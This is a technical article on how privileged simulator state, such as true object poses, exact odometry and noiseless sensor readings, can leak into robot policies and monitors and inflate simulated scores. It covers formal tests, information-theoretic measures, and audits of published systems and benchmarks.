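# Privileged simulator state in deployable robot policies: how it leaks and how to test for it

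## What privileged simulator state is and when its use is a leak

A physics simulator is a program that computes how a robot and the objects around it move. At every time step it stores the position, orientation and speed of each body, together with masses, friction coefficients and contact forces, and uses them to calculate the next step. These values make up the simulator's state. Engineers train and test robot software in simulators because breaking a simulated arm costs nothing and thousands of attempts can run in parallel. A physical robot has only cameras, encoders that measure its joint angles and perhaps some touch sensors, and it must infer the rest of the state from their readings.

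Privileged state is any quantity that the simulator can supply but the deployed robot cannot measure. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of 113 learning-based methods for multi-fingered hands, lists an object's pose (position and orientation) and velocity, contact forces, mass and friction as examples. *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (2026), which concerns robot agents that learn a task from a demonstration, also treats information beyond physics as privileged: the objects' 3D models, perfect labels for every pixel, the expert's trajectories and the check that decides whether an attempt succeeded.

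Whether a quantity is privileged depends on what the robot can measure where it is deployed. In *PTLD*, Chen, Mukadam and colleagues (2026) studied a robot hand that turns an object between its fingers. In simulation, adding the object's pose to the policy's inputs raised the rotation score from 141.9 to 168.6. They then built a real work cell that measured the pose, with some noise, using several cameras and markers on the object. They ran the policy there and used the recordings to train a second policy that needs only touch and joint readings. The pose could be measured inside the cell, so it is privileged only when the hand is used elsewhere.

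A simulated arm must pick up a cube from a table. The cube's true position along the table is x. A camera on the arm's wrist photographs the scene, and vision software turns the image into an estimate x̂ = x + e, where e is the error. The image is a deployable input because the real robot will have one too, with whatever blur and delay its camera has. The estimate x̂ is a percept, an estimate of the world computed from deployable inputs. The policy is the program or network that turns deployable inputs into commands for the arm. A monitor reports failure, danger or success while the arm is still moving. The evaluator scores the attempt and is allowed to read x to do so.

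Suppose the cube is 5 cm wide and the gripper opens to 8 cm, so a grasp works if the gripper arrives within 1.5 cm of the cube's centre. Suppose also that e is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1.5 cm. In simulation, a policy that steers to x̂ picks up the cube in about 68% of attempts, and a policy that steers to x picks it up every time. Only the 68% figure can serve as a forecast for the robot, because the policy has no access to x on the hardware.

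The gap can be larger than that in practice. *DeCoNav-Act* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of mobile robots in simulated homes, including trials that began just before one robot had to set something up for another, such as leaving a mug within its reach. The paper's own agent, running on the language model GPT-6.1-sol, succeeded in 4.1% of these trials, and in 33.7% when it was given true object poses, grasp states and navigation waypoints. The paper labels the latter runs as oracle-guided. If it had not disclosed the extra data, readers would have credited the agent with about eight times the success rate its sensors could support. A leak is privileged information that influences a policy or monitor at run time even though the deployed robot would not have it.

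### Scoring, labelling and training

Many uses of privileged state are harmless, and often they are necessary. An evaluator has to determine whether a cube left the table, and the simulator's record is the best evidence. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, the evaluator credits a placement only if the right object rests in the target region, free of the gripper where the task requires it, and stays stable for half a second. The policy may not query that score, or a checklist of partial goals, and then continue the same attempt. If the environment signals that the episode is over, the episode ends. Before the evaluation, they also had a privileged planner carry out every candidate task once, and discarded the tasks it could not complete. The planner takes no part in the scored runs.

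Labelling data for a monitor works on the same principle. Suppose the monitor must report whether the fingers hold the cube. The simulator has the answer at every instant, so engineers can label each camera image and gripper reading with it and train the monitor to predict the label from those inputs. At run time the monitor receives only the image and the gripper reading. It is easy to confuse privileged state with information the robot will have at run time, because a variable called "grasped" may be a true contact state or merely a record of the last command. Wu and colleagues insist that a gripper commanded to close and an object securely held are two separate observations.

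Systems that use language models to write or review robot skills similarly use privileged information before deployment, but convey it as text. *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* describes a rehearsal stage in which a reviewing model receives a ground-truth diagnosis of each failure, and a deployment stage with no privileged tools. In *Skill2Real* (2026), which develops skills in simulation for use on hardware, an evaluator inspects the simulator's state during training, and a Verifier converts the evidence into feedback phrased in terms of what the robot can observe. The robot can call neither component, and the Verifier is absent at deployment.

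A third use is teacher-student training, also called distillation. Engineers first train a teacher policy by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error under a numerical reward, and they give the teacher x. They then train a second network, the student, to reproduce the teacher's commands from camera images and joint readings. Only the student goes onto the robot. NVIDIA's *Leveraging Privileged Information*, part of a course on its simulation software, illustrates the stages with a grasping project called DextrAH-G, whose teacher received the true poses of objects and whose student received depth images. Chen and colleagues write the quantity that the student's training reduces as

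‖ teacher's action(privileged inputs) − student's action(sensor history) ‖,

and describe a variant that matches the two networks' internal representations instead of their actions. In both, the student drives the robot during this stage while the teacher supplies the target for whatever situation the student has got into. The student therefore trains on the consequences of its own mistakes, which a recording of flawless teacher runs would never contain.

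Abuelsamen counts 23 methods out of 113 that distil a privileged teacher into a deployable student. He treats his counts as lower bounds, since a method whose paper leaves out a feature looks the same in his table as a method without it. Hora, one of the methods he describes, compresses nine hidden properties of the object into eight numbers, and its student estimates those numbers from the last 30 steps of joint readings. Learning from human demonstrations is a competing approach, used in 22 of the 34 papers he found from 2025.

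The critic can also use privileged state without causing a leak. Many reinforcement-learning methods train two networks, an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Training makes the actor's choices more or less likely according to whether events turned out better or worse than the critic's estimate. Engineers discard the critic after training, so they can give it privileged state without making the actor depend on that state. In NVIDIA's example, which is close to the one above, the policy receives images of a cube and the critic receives the cube's true state. Abuelsamen reports an early case from OpenAI in which the critic received object orientation and velocities that the policy lacked. According to a footnote there, the designers had accidentally left the object's current orientation out of the policy's inputs. A leak results from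 the opposite mistake, giving the policy information it was not meant to have.

### Side effects that are not leaks

Privileged training can still produce a bad policy. Suppose a screen hides the cube, which is equally likely to be 10 cm left or right of the middle, and the wrist camera cannot tell which until the arm leans over to look. The teacher receives the cube's position, x, so it reaches straight for the correct side without leaning over. The student gets the same image in both cases. If it is trained to minimise the squared difference from the teacher's command, the best it can do is output the average of the two commands, which sends the gripper to the middle, where there is no cube.

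A student that copied the teacher's whole range of behaviour would do somewhat better. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) defines imitation without distortion as choosing actions with the same probabilities as the expert, given the history of observations and actions. Behind the screen, such a student would go left half the time and right half the time, and would miss in half its attempts. One look would show it which way to go, but the teacher never looks, so the student has no example of looking to imitate. In the lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Lee (2026) concludes that if a teacher relies on a fact the student cannot infer from its history, exact imitation may be impossible, and the student needs either a robust response of its own or more sensors.

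A privileged critic that receives only the physical state has a subtler fault, which is that it gives the policy no credit for gathering information. Suppose the arm is in the same pose and the cube is in the same place at two moments, one before the arm has looked behind the screen and one after. The policy is more likely to succeed from the second moment, because it will reach to the correct side instead of guessing. The critic must still output the same value for both moments because the physical state is identical.

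Baisero and Amato (2022), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, turned this into theorems. The value of a state, taken without reference to time or history, is in general not a well-defined quantity when the policy acts on its history. Where it is well defined, it is in general biased. Their proof takes two histories that justify the same beliefs about the hidden state but lead the policy to act differently. The two histories then have different true values, while the average of the state values over those beliefs is the same for both, so it must be wrong for at least one. The repair is to give the critic the history h as well as the state s. Averaged over the states that are possible given the history, the value is then exactly right:

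V(h) = E[ V(h, s) | h ].

They tested this on eight navigation tasks with 20 runs per setting. The state-only critic was competitive on one task, but on the others it failed, settled on inferior behaviour or became unstable. In two tasks the agent has to visit a "priest" to find out which of two exits is the good one, much as the arm has to look behind the screen. Only agents trained with a critic that had both history and state learned to solve these two. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) extended the result from the full state to any signal that depends on the state, including the action a privileged expert would take. The expected update to the policy stays the same as long as the critic also has the history. These guarantees concern exact values, which a trained critic only approximates, so the choice of signal still affects how quickly and steadily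 the policy learns.

How much this matters depends on how much of the state is hidden from the policy. Baisero and Amato show that the bias disappears if every observation reveals the full state and the policy acts on the latest observation alone, and they expect a state-only critic to help when a task nearly meets these conditions. The effect is probably slight when a cube is in plain view, but when the cube is behind a screen, it can determine whether the arm ever learns to look for it.

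None of these faults is a leak, because training used x to shape the policy's parameters but the finished policy does not take x as input. The student that reaches for the middle of the screen does so both in simulation and on hardware, and its low simulated score reflects the failure. Anyone who treats every privileged training method as a leak will reject a fifth of the surveyed work on robot hands for the wrong reason.

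### Two conditions

*RegHarness* (2026), which studies robots whose control programs are written by a language model, defines leakage as privileged data that reaches either the text a model reads at run time or the code the policy executes. It lists object poses and sizes, the thresholds of the success check, numbers tuned against ground truth, and facts about a single episode. This list is useful to an auditor, but a general definition also has to cover routes that nobody thought to list, so it helps to define leakage in terms of information instead of variables. A policy is then free of leaks if it meets one condition and its inputs meet another.

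The policy condition concerns three things. H is the permitted history: every permitted input up to the present, along with the policy's own past commands. S is the hidden state, here the cube's position x. A is the action the policy now takes. The condition is

I(A; S | H) = 0.

The symbol I stands for conditional mutual information, usually measured in bits. It measures how much someone who already has all of H could still learn about S by observing A. It is the average over runs of log₂[ p(a | h, s) / p(a | h) ], and it equals zero exactly when the policy's action probabilities, given the history, are the same for every hidden state. A noninterference test probes this directly by changing the hidden state while holding the history fixed. Actions can still be related to x when I is zero. A competent arm's commands should follow the cube around the table, but only through x̂ and the rest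 of the history.

Mutual information also measures the size of a leak. Suppose the cube can lie anywhere along a wide table, and the policy's command mixes the estimated position x̂ with the true position x, as (1 − k)x̂ + kx, plus random jitter with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. If the camera error is 1.5 cm, as before, the policy leaks ½ log₂(1 + 9k²) bits.

| Weight k on the true position | Information about x beyond H | Successful grasps in simulation |
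|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 66% |
| 0.1 | 0.06 bits | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.85 bits | 90% |
| 1 | 1.66 bits | 99.7% |

A weight of one tenth leaks almost nothing by this measure but still adds more than four percentage points to the score, which is enough to reorder a leaderboard. A leak estimate close to zero therefore does not rule out a significant effect on the score.

H has to be the whole history, because conditioning on the latest image alone would give false alarms. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* works through a task in which an early cue reveals two binary facts, one about how to grasp and one about where to place. The policy must remember both facts until the grasp, and the second until the placement. When it grasps, its action reflects a fact that the current image does not show. A tester who looked only at that image would mistake the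 policy's memory for a leak.

The probabilities also have to cover scenes as varied as those the robot will meet. If the cube sits at the same spot in every test, there is nothing left to learn about x, so I(A; S | H) is zero for every policy, including one with the cube's coordinates hard-coded.

The input condition requires each permitted input to carry no more information about the world in simulation than it does on the robot. For the cube, the simulated x̂ must be no more precise than the real one. Strictly, it must be possible to imitate the simulated reading by degrading the real one, for instance by adding noise. A sensor's noise floor, the smallest difference it can distinguish from its own error, therefore limits how precise the simulated reading can be. The tester declares which inputs are permitted. Wu and colleagues gave some of their agents a room layout taken from the simulator's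 files, and said so in the results. Such a map is a fair input if the robot will also have one.

*Eureka* (2026), a paper about AI systems that do scientific research, uses a similar pair of conditions. It assumes that an agent's policy does not take the hidden evaluation content as an input and that none of the agent's observations vary with that content. It then proves, step by step, that the agent's record has the same distribution whatever the hidden content is. A robot cannot meet the second condition, because its camera image has to vary with the cube's position to be useful. For a robot, the input condition therefore has to compare the policy's inputs with what the hardware can provide.

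With the cube, either condition can fail while the other holds. Suppose the simulated camera has the same 1.5 cm error as the real one, but the policy calls a grasp-planning tool that internally reads x from the simulator. The input condition holds and the policy condition fails. If the policy instead uses only x̂, but the simulated camera's programmer leaves e at zero, the policy condition holds, the input condition fails, and the score is again 100%. Wu and colleagues explicitly rule out one case of this second kind, in which the policy receives the simulator's exact robot pose as "odom", the usual label for odometry, a robot's running estimate of its own movement. Reading the policy's code would not reveal this problem. Both conditions also apply to monitors, with the monitor's report in place of A. A monitor fails the policy condition if it reads the simulator's contact state, and the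 input condition if it reads a gripper sensor with impossibly clean output.

The input condition refers to "each" input, but the comparison with the hardware has to cover the inputs jointly. Suppose the robot has two cameras that share a calibration error, so both are wrong by the same amount in the same direction. Averaging them doesn't reduce the error, and the arm still succeeds 68% of the time. If the simulator draws the two errors independently, each simulated camera is individually as accurate as its real counterpart, but the average has an error of only 1.06 cm and the arm succeeds 84% of the time.

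Another reason to check the inputs first is that a test of the policy condition can miss a direct read of the simulator. If the simulated camera is perfect, H already contains x, so a policy that also reads x from the simulator gains no information. I(A; S | H) is then zero, and the policy passes. The test can detect the read only after someone adds realistic error to the simulated camera.

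## Direct reads of simulator variables

A direct read is a leak in which the policy, or a tool it calls, obtains a simulator variable itself. Direct reads are easy to cause because much of the software around a simulated robot has to handle true values. For example, the code that draws the camera image needs the cube's exact position.

### One control step

DeCoNav-Act, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, has 500 household tasks, such as carrying a mug from one room to another, for teams of two or three robots in NVIDIA's simulator Isaac Sim. The robots are identical in 350 tasks and have different bodies in the other 150, so a tall robot may have to fetch an object from a high shelf for a smaller one. The physics advances 120 times per second and the robots receive new commands every four physics steps, so a control step lasts one thirtieth of a second. Language models choose the actions,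 and the physics keeps running while they compute.

For the arm and the cube, a control step goes like this:

1. The simulator applies the current command and computes where the arm and the cube are a thirtieth of a second later. The cube's true position x is now in memory.
2. The environment, which is the code between the simulator and the policy, assembles the observations. It renders the wrist camera's image, for which it needs x, and copies the joint angles. One more line of code would copy x as well.
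3. Tools compute further quantities, such as the estimate x̂, a map of the room or a path for the gripper. A tool that runs inside the simulation program can look up x instead of estimating it.
4. The policy chooses a command. If the policy is a program with access to the simulator's objects, it can read x without any tool.
5. A controller carries out the command and returns a status, such as "done" or "grasp failed". Both the movement and the status can depend on x.

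Privileged state can enter through the controller, which is easy to overlook because it runs after the policy has made its choice. In EMOS, a system for teams of robots described by Wu and colleagues, the skills use ground-truth information about the world and attach objects to the gripper with contact physics switched off. A policy that calls such a skill may have no privileged state in its own inputs. It names the mug, and the skill looks up the mug's true position.

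A returned status can be just as useful to the policy. Suppose the arm must pick up a thin card and succeeds in 68% of attempts, and the finger encoders read the same whether the fingers hold the card or close on nothing. If the grasp tool checks the simulator's contact state and returns "failed", the policy can retry whenever a grasp fails. Up to three attempts with independent errors would raise the success rate to 1 − 0.32³, or 97%. With the 5 cm cube, the same status would add little, because fingers that miss the cube close completely and the encoder readings already reveal the miss. Wu and colleagues' ban on querying the evaluator also applies to tools, although a tool may report its own planning failure, tracking error or visual confidence.

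### Observation groups and modes

Training with a privileged critic, as in NVIDIA's cube example, requires one environment to produce two sets of observations, commonly as one named group of fields for the policy and another for the critic. Suppose the policy's group contains the image, seven joint angles, seven joint speeds and the gripper opening, and the critic's group adds the cube's three coordinates. Suppose an engineer then rebuilds the policy's list from the critic's and forgets to delete the coordinates. If the environment joins the numeric fields into one vector, the only visible change is that the policy receives 18 numbers instead of 15. After retraining, the policy can steer to the true coordinates and pick up the cube every time.

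This mistake tends to show up when the policy moves to hardware, and by then the simulated result may already be in a paper. No sensor supplies the last three numbers, so either the program stops with an error or someone uses x̂ instead and the success rate falls back to 68%.

Many benchmarks deliberately give agents true simulator state. Wu and colleagues compared 12 earlier benchmarks by their main setting and found that six give agents object identities or poses from the simulator. Habitat 3.0, where a robot and a simulated human tidy a home, provides object positions and goals as 3D coordinates. PARTNR, which also pairs a robot with a simulated human, supplies a graph of the world built from ground-truth annotations. CoCoBench uses the simulator's records to build the menu of actions an agent may choose from, so the menu can contain information that no camera has captured. These choices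 make sense for research on planning, where perception would only interfere, and readers can allow for them as long as the papers declare them.

Policies in the same simulation framework can receive different kinds of input, so a reader needs to know the observation mode, the setting that determines what the environment returns. RoboFactory and ManiSkill-HAB, a benchmark for tidying homes, both use ManiSkill, a framework for simulated manipulation. RoboFactory's policies act on camera images, while ManiSkill-HAB includes the true poses of targets in its observations.

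### Fields with misleading names

A true value from the simulator is harder to catch when it has the same name as a real sensor reading. The physical robot also has a field with that name, so the software runs without an error but the robot performs worse.

The standard example of a direct read is the robot's exact pose, copied from the simulator and labelled "odom". NVIDIA's *Navigation Stack*, the documentation of a software package for mobile robots, describes two estimates of a robot's position. The odometry estimator uses the wheels and inertial sensors, and its estimate is consistent over short distances but may drift. The localizer compares laser scans with a map, and its estimate does not drift but may jump. The simulator's pose does neither, so it is better than any estimate either module can produce.

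In one family of tasks in DeCoNav-Act, a robot 40 cm wide has to drive into an aisle 50 cm wide, which leaves 5 cm on each side. If the robot steers by odometry alone and its heading is wrong by one degree, it drifts sideways by 5 cm after 2.9 m and touches the furniture. If it reads its exact pose from the simulator, it can drive down the middle every time. A good policy on a real robot would also correct its course from camera images, but a policy that has the exact pose never needs to, and its score is no evidence that it could.

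Exact poses from the simulator also give a team of robots a shared coordinate frame. If two robots have poses in the simulator's world frame, one can send the other a mug's coordinates and the other can drive straight there. Real robots first have to work out how their frames relate, unless someone measures their starting positions. Wu and colleagues require each robot's odometry to start in its own arbitrary frame.

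"Proprioception" is a broader label and hides more. It means a robot's sensing of its own body, such as joint angles, joint speeds and the opening of the gripper. Wu and colleagues warn against including the simulator's world-frame base velocity, which is the exact speed of the robot's base along the fixed axes of the simulated room. It sounds harmless, but a policy with memory can add it up:

p(t) = p(0) + Σ vₖ Δt,

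where p is the position of the base, vₖ the velocity at control step k and Δt the length of a step. With exact velocities, the sum gives an almost exact displacement. With a real speed measurement that is off by a constant 1 cm/s, the position would be wrong by 60 cm after a minute. The velocity also reveals the heading. When the robot drives straight ahead, the direction of v in the room is the direction the robot faces, so the field doubles as a perfect compass.

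Virtual base joints can also leak the robot's location. A simulator may represent a wheeled base as a body that slides along two virtual joints, whose positions are the base's true coordinates. Code that copies every joint position into the observation, a reasonable-looking definition of proprioception, therefore also copies the robot's exact location.

Camera calibration can have the same effect. To convert a pixel with a measured depth into a point in space, software needs the camera's pose. A robot can compute the pose relative to its own base, T(base→camera), from its joint angles and a fixed calibration, and this is the only method Wu and colleagues allow. A simulator can instead supply the camera's pose in the room, T(room→camera), with each image. From the two, anyone can recover the pose of the base:

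T(room→base) = T(room→camera) · T(base→camera)⁻¹.

Each T represents a position and an orientation, and the exponent −1 reverses the transformation. An environment that leaves out the robot's pose but includes this kind of calibration therefore still supplies the pose.

### Planners and grasp proposers

A policy can benefit from hidden state without receiving any coordinates itself, if a tool uses that state on its behalf. The most common such tools are motion planners. For example, NVlabs' *cuRobo*, a software library that computes robot motions and checks them for collisions, needs a goal and a description of the obstacles. Both can come from either the simulator or sensors.

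Strands Labs packages the cuRobo planner as a robot policy that takes the target pose as an argument and ignores camera images. A run leaks privileged state if a script read that pose from the simulator, but not if a vision system estimated it. The planner's code is the same in both cases, so whether a run leaks depends on the caller.

The same goes for obstacles. In *Curobo_ros v2*, a package that connects cuRobo to the robot software ROS 2, depth cameras supply the scene that the planner checks for collisions. In a simulator, loading the exact shape and position of every piece of furniture is often easier. The planner then routes the arm around a chair that no camera has captured. On hardware, with only depth images, the planner would treat that space as free or unknown, and the arm would hit the chair or stop.

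A planner that returns only "path found" or "no path" can still reveal where hidden obstacles are. Suppose a policy can request plans without driving, and a hidden table begins somewhere along a one-metre line. The policy can request a plan to the midpoint, use the answer to tell which half contains the boundary of the blocked area, and repeat the test at the middle of that half. Seven answers narrow the boundary down to 100/2⁷ cm, less than a centimetre. Few policies would search like this on purpose, but any policy that retries after a refusal gets some of the same information.

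A grasp proposer, which suggests where to place the fingers, raises the same problem with the shape of the object. A box 5 cm long and a box 15 cm long can look identical when seen end-on, so a proposer that uses only the image cannot distinguish them. A proposer that reads the box's 3D model suggests a grasp at the midpoint, 2.5 cm behind the front face for the short box and 7.5 cm behind it for the long one. The policy receives only the suggested grasp, but that grasp encodes the hidden length.

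### The inspection of ASPIRE

One published inspection found several of these reads in a single system. *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu et al., 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes programs for a robot, examines records of failed runs and stores successful repairs as reusable skills. The tests included two tasks from BEHAVIOR-1K, a collection of simulated household activities, in which the robot had to drive to a soda can or a radio and pick it up. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the language model, the system succeeded in 88% of held-out trials on both tasks, and with Claude Opus 5.5 it succeeded in all of them.

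Wu and colleagues wanted to use ASPIRE as a baseline for DeCoNav-Act, so they examined its code for BEHAVIOR and replaced the inputs that a real robot would not have.

| Function | Source in the inspected code | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Odometry | Exact simulator poses | An estimator that works from sensor data |
| Navigation | The scene's traversability map and shortest paths | A map built from what the robots have observed |
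| Arm motion planning | The simulator's collision world | Obstacle shapes reconstructed from depth images |
| Ignoring the target as an obstacle | Hidden bounding boxes of objects | Shapes derived from observations |

A traversability map marks where a robot's base can stand or drive. Stanford's BEHAVIOR documentation lists a ready-made example, so the map takes little effort to use. The collision world is the set of shapes the simulator uses to detect contact. The table's last row is included because a planner normally keeps the arm away from every object but has to make an exception for the one the gripper is about to hold.

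In their comparison of benchmarks, Wu and colleagues classify BEHAVIOR-1K as sensor-based because its observations are images. This is consistent with their findings on ASPIRE, because the classification covers what the benchmark gives a policy, and a research team can still add tools that read the simulator. BEHAVIOR did not require such tools. According to the same inspection, RAX, another system in which language models write robot programs, already came close to using only sensor inputs there. It computed its odometry by adding up the velocity of the robot's body, and its preview of arm motions contained only the robot.

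This account is only a few sentences long and rests on one team's reading of one revision of another team's code. It does not measure how much ASPIRE's own scores depended on these inputs. The ASPIRE paper neither confirms nor contradicts it. Lu and colleagues write that they used the same programming interface for perception, geometry and motion planning in all their simulated benchmarks, but they do not specify where the BEHAVIOR version gets its odometry, maps or obstacles.

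The instructions for the program-writing model include a list of forbidden functions, and a coordinating model checks proposed skills against the policy on permitted ones. These rules can stop a program from querying the simulator for the radio's position, but they don't stop a permitted navigation function from reading the simulator's map internally. The inspection describes this second kind of read.

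The model also receives the tools' outputs while it is being scored. In the BEHAVIOR runs, the model writes its program block by block, and before each block it receives a record of the preceding ones, which can include object poses and the results of motion planning. Such results proved useful in one of Lu and colleagues' debugging examples, where the robot had found the radio but the navigation function kept returning a planning error. The model worked out that its chosen destinations were within about 20 cm of the table's edge, inside the safety margin, and wrote a routine that approaches from other directions. If the function checked those destinations against the simulator's own map, each error gave the model exact information about the table's position. A map built from depth images would have shown the edge less precisely, or missed it where the cameras had not captured it.

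ASPIRE's results on physical robots do not depend on these inputs. The hardware had its own perception and control software, and the model wrote new programs for it, using skills from simulation as written guidance. A real two-armed robot lifted a soda can in 19 of 20 trials with that guidance and in 13 of 20 without it. Status messages on the hardware also gave less information than those in simulation. A successful call confirmed only that the arm had made the commanded movement, and the model had to judge from images and measurements whether the task was done.

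DeCoNav-Act gives a rough idea of how much one of the replaced inputs, the declared map of rooms and fixed obstacles, improves performance. Wu and colleagues ran their adapted versions of ASPIRE and RAX with and without the map. It raised the share of navigation targets reached from 11.0% to 41.9% for ASPIRE and from 10.3% to 40.0% for RAX. These gains of about 30 percentage points are much larger than the difference between the two systems, which was less than two points with or without the map. The figures do not carry over to ASPIRE's original tasks, which involved one robot, different language models and a period of practice that the adapted version did not get.

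## Sensor readings that reveal more in simulation than on a robot

In an indirect channel, privileged information leaks to the policy inside something the policy is allowed to use, often a sensor reading. Every robot arm measures its joint angles, for example, so they are permitted inputs. But a simulator gives those angles to seven digits or more, with no measurement error, and gives the same digits whenever it repeats a movement.

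Suppose the arm is holding a block whose mass should be hidden from the policy. A motor holding a position gives slightly under load, so a heavier block lowers the gripper further. If one block lowers it 0.2 mm more than another, that difference appears in the simulated joint angles every time, and a network trained on those angles can learn to tell the blocks apart. On a physical arm, play in the gears and small calibration errors would probably hide a difference that small.

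The gap between simulation and robot is wider for joint speeds, because many robots compute them from successive angles. An encoder with 4,096 positions per turn resolves 0.088°. If the software reads it 50 times a second and divides each change by the elapsed time, it can only measure speed in steps of 4.4° per second. A simulator can report speeds as close as 10.000° and 10.001° per second.

Simulated contact readings can include kinds of information that a real touch sensor doesn't provide, as well as being more precise. A physics engine keeps a list of the bodies that are touching and the forces between them. A "touch" field copied from this list can reveal which object the robot's finger has touched, and can register a force far too small for a real sensor pad to detect.

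### Calculating a noise floor

How much a reading gives away depends on the size of the difference relative to the error. Suppose a reading averages μ for the light block and μ + d for the heavy one, the two blocks are equally likely, and the error is normally distributed with standard deviation s. The best rule is to answer "heavy" whenever the reading is above the midpoint, μ + d/2. This rule fails only if the error exceeds d/2 in the wrong direction, so it is right with probability

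Φ(d/2s),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For d = 0.2 mm:

| Error s of one reading | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.02 mm | over 99.99% |
| 0.05 mm | 97.7% |
| 0.1 mm | 84.1% |
| 0.2 mm | 69.1% |
| 0.5 mm | 57.9% |
| 2 mm | 52.0% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and reaching 95% requires d to be about 3.3 times s. Only the ratio of d to s matters, so if the simulator leaves s at zero, even a tiny difference identifies the block.

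A policy with memory, or a monitor that summarises a whole episode, can exceed the accuracies in the table by averaging many readings. If the errors of n readings are independent, the accuracy rises to Φ(d√n/2s). With s = 2 mm, a hundred readings raise it from 52% to 69%, and a thousand raise it to 94%. Averaging improves computed speeds even more. The average speed over two seconds depends only on the first and last angles, so for the encoder above it comes in steps of 0.044° per second, a hundred times finer than the steps in a single computed speed.

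Real sensors limit this gain, because part of their error, such as a slightly wrong zero position, stays the same throughout a run. If this constant part has standard deviation b from one run to the next, the accuracy is

Φ( d / (2√(b² + s²/n)) ),

which can never exceed Φ(d/2b). With b = 0.5 mm the limit is 58%, however long the policy waits. An engineer who adds fresh noise at every simulated step but no constant offset therefore leaves the channel open to any policy that can average.

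Some simulators leave sensor noise to the user. The physics engine MuJoCo no longer adds noise to sensor readings as of version 3.1.4, released in April 2024, but its model files still have a field for the noise level. A value in that field therefore doesn't show that the readings contain noise.

### Three flaws in one benchmark

Li, Xu and colleagues, in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, measured how much a policy must remember during the wait between a cue, such as which slot an object belongs in, and the action that depends on it. The measurements are valid only if the policy's observations during the wait don't reveal the cue again. To check this, they trained probes, which are classifiers that try to predict a hidden quantity from the policy's observations. If a probe beats chance when it should only be able to guess, the observations contain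 information the designers did not intend. The probes, together with measurements of the policies' memories, exposed three flaws.

The smallest signal was in the contacts. Without sensor noise, position differences of less than a millimetre revealed the object's mass with 79–93% accuracy. One possible cause is that physics engines often treat a contact like a very stiff spring, so heavier objects sink in further. With a stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre, a 1 kg object sinks in by 0.2 mm and a 2 kg object by 0.4 mm, which is enough to tell them apart when the readings have no error.

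Li and colleagues repaired the task by adding 2 mm of sensor noise and replacing the physical grasp with a non-contact attachment, in which the simulator fixes the object to the gripper. By the formula above, a difference of 1 mm under 2 mm of noise allows at most 60% accuracy from one reading but 87% from twenty independent ones, so the noise alone might not have hidden the difference from a policy with memory. In the repaired task, a probe that received several observations at a time picked the correct mass group out of four in 18–26% of cases, where chance is 25%. However, the attachment makes the simulation less realistic because the arm can no longer drop the object, so success in this task is not evidence that a grasp would hold.

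Contact artefacts can also distort a score directly. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) examined tasks in which a robot places objects into thin-walled containers, and found a contact artefact in most of the failures of two policies. A fixed collision-detection threshold in PhysX, the physics engine in Isaac Sim, caused the artefact by producing contacts where none existed. With a smaller threshold, the policy LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new attempts, up from 89. Audits of four further benchmarks found artefacts on both PhysX and MuJoCo. The audits looked for failures caused by the simulator and did not test whether a policy could extract hidden information from the artefacts. The results suggest that the problem is not confined to one engine and that engineers can sometimes fix it at the source instead of masking it with noise.

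The second flaw appeared in a task where the arm has to weigh an object. The object belongs to one of four mass classes between 0.1 and 2.5 kg, and nothing displays its mass. The arm lifts the object, holds it for four steps and puts it back. The arm sags under load, so the gripper's height differs by 7.5–15 mm between neighbouring classes. With 2 mm of sensor noise, a single height reading distinguishes two neighbouring classes with at least 97% accuracy, so the policy is meant to use this evidence. After putting the object back, the arm hovers for 6 or 20 steps, then grasps the object from the side assigned to its mass class.

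In the first recording, a probe recovered the mass class with 88.5% accuracy from the observations made while the policy hovered, so the policy did not have to remember the mass. The loaded arm had set the object down 1–11 mm too far forward and slightly turned. The size of this error depended on the mass, so the object's resting pose indicated its class. The 2 mm of noise was too small to mask the offsets.

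Li and colleagues corrected this with a simulated fixture that returns the released object to its starting pose and holds it 3 mm above the table during the last step of the weighing phase. Overwriting the object's position had not worked, because friction anchors that the simulator had stored from the earlier contact dragged the object back. With the fixture, the probe's accuracy fell to chance (about 25%) during the wait but still reached 98% during the weighing.

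A real arm sags too, and a good camera might detect a shift of several millimetres, so the resting pose is not necessarily a leak in a policy meant for hardware. It would be one if the shift were smaller on the real arm, depended on the mass differently, or fell below the camera's noise floor. In any case, it spoils a memory benchmark, because the policy can infer the mass from the pose instead of remembering it.

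The third flaw was in the timing of the camera images. In a version of the task that used them, the simulator recorded the numerical observations before each step but rendered the image after the arm had carried it out. When the policy had to choose a slot, the image therefore already showed the demonstrating arm moving toward the correct one. A camera on a real robot would not provide this cue, because its images arrive late.

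Prediction error did not reveal the problem, because every policy predicted the first placement action without error. But the policies' memories contained no information about the slot during the wait, although the task requires one bit. A policy that acts correctly on a fact it has not retained must be getting that fact from its current input. The researchers therefore trained a probe on single frames. It identified the slot every time from frames of the placement phase and performed at chance on frames of the wait, which revealed the one-step offset.

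The team recorded the data again with the correct timing. At the first placement step, the probe was now right 45% of the time, less than the 52% it would have scored by always predicting the more common slot. Only two of eight policies learned to remember the slot, and the other six got it wrong in 38–53% of cases. The early frames had made it look as if all the policies had mastered a task that most of them could not learn. Because of these three discoveries, the team planted leaks of known size to check whether the same diagnostics would catch them.

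### A monitor that looks for false successes

Monitors have the same problem, because they often have to infer an outcome from weak signals. In simulation, the usual success check is a rule about where the object ends up. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, point out that such a rule needs the object's exact pose, which a physics engine provides but perception can only estimate. A physical robot therefore needs another check, and a simple one may use only the robot's joint readings. When that check is wrong, the robot may record a failed episode as successful (a false success). If the episode ends up in a training set, the next policy learns to imitate it.

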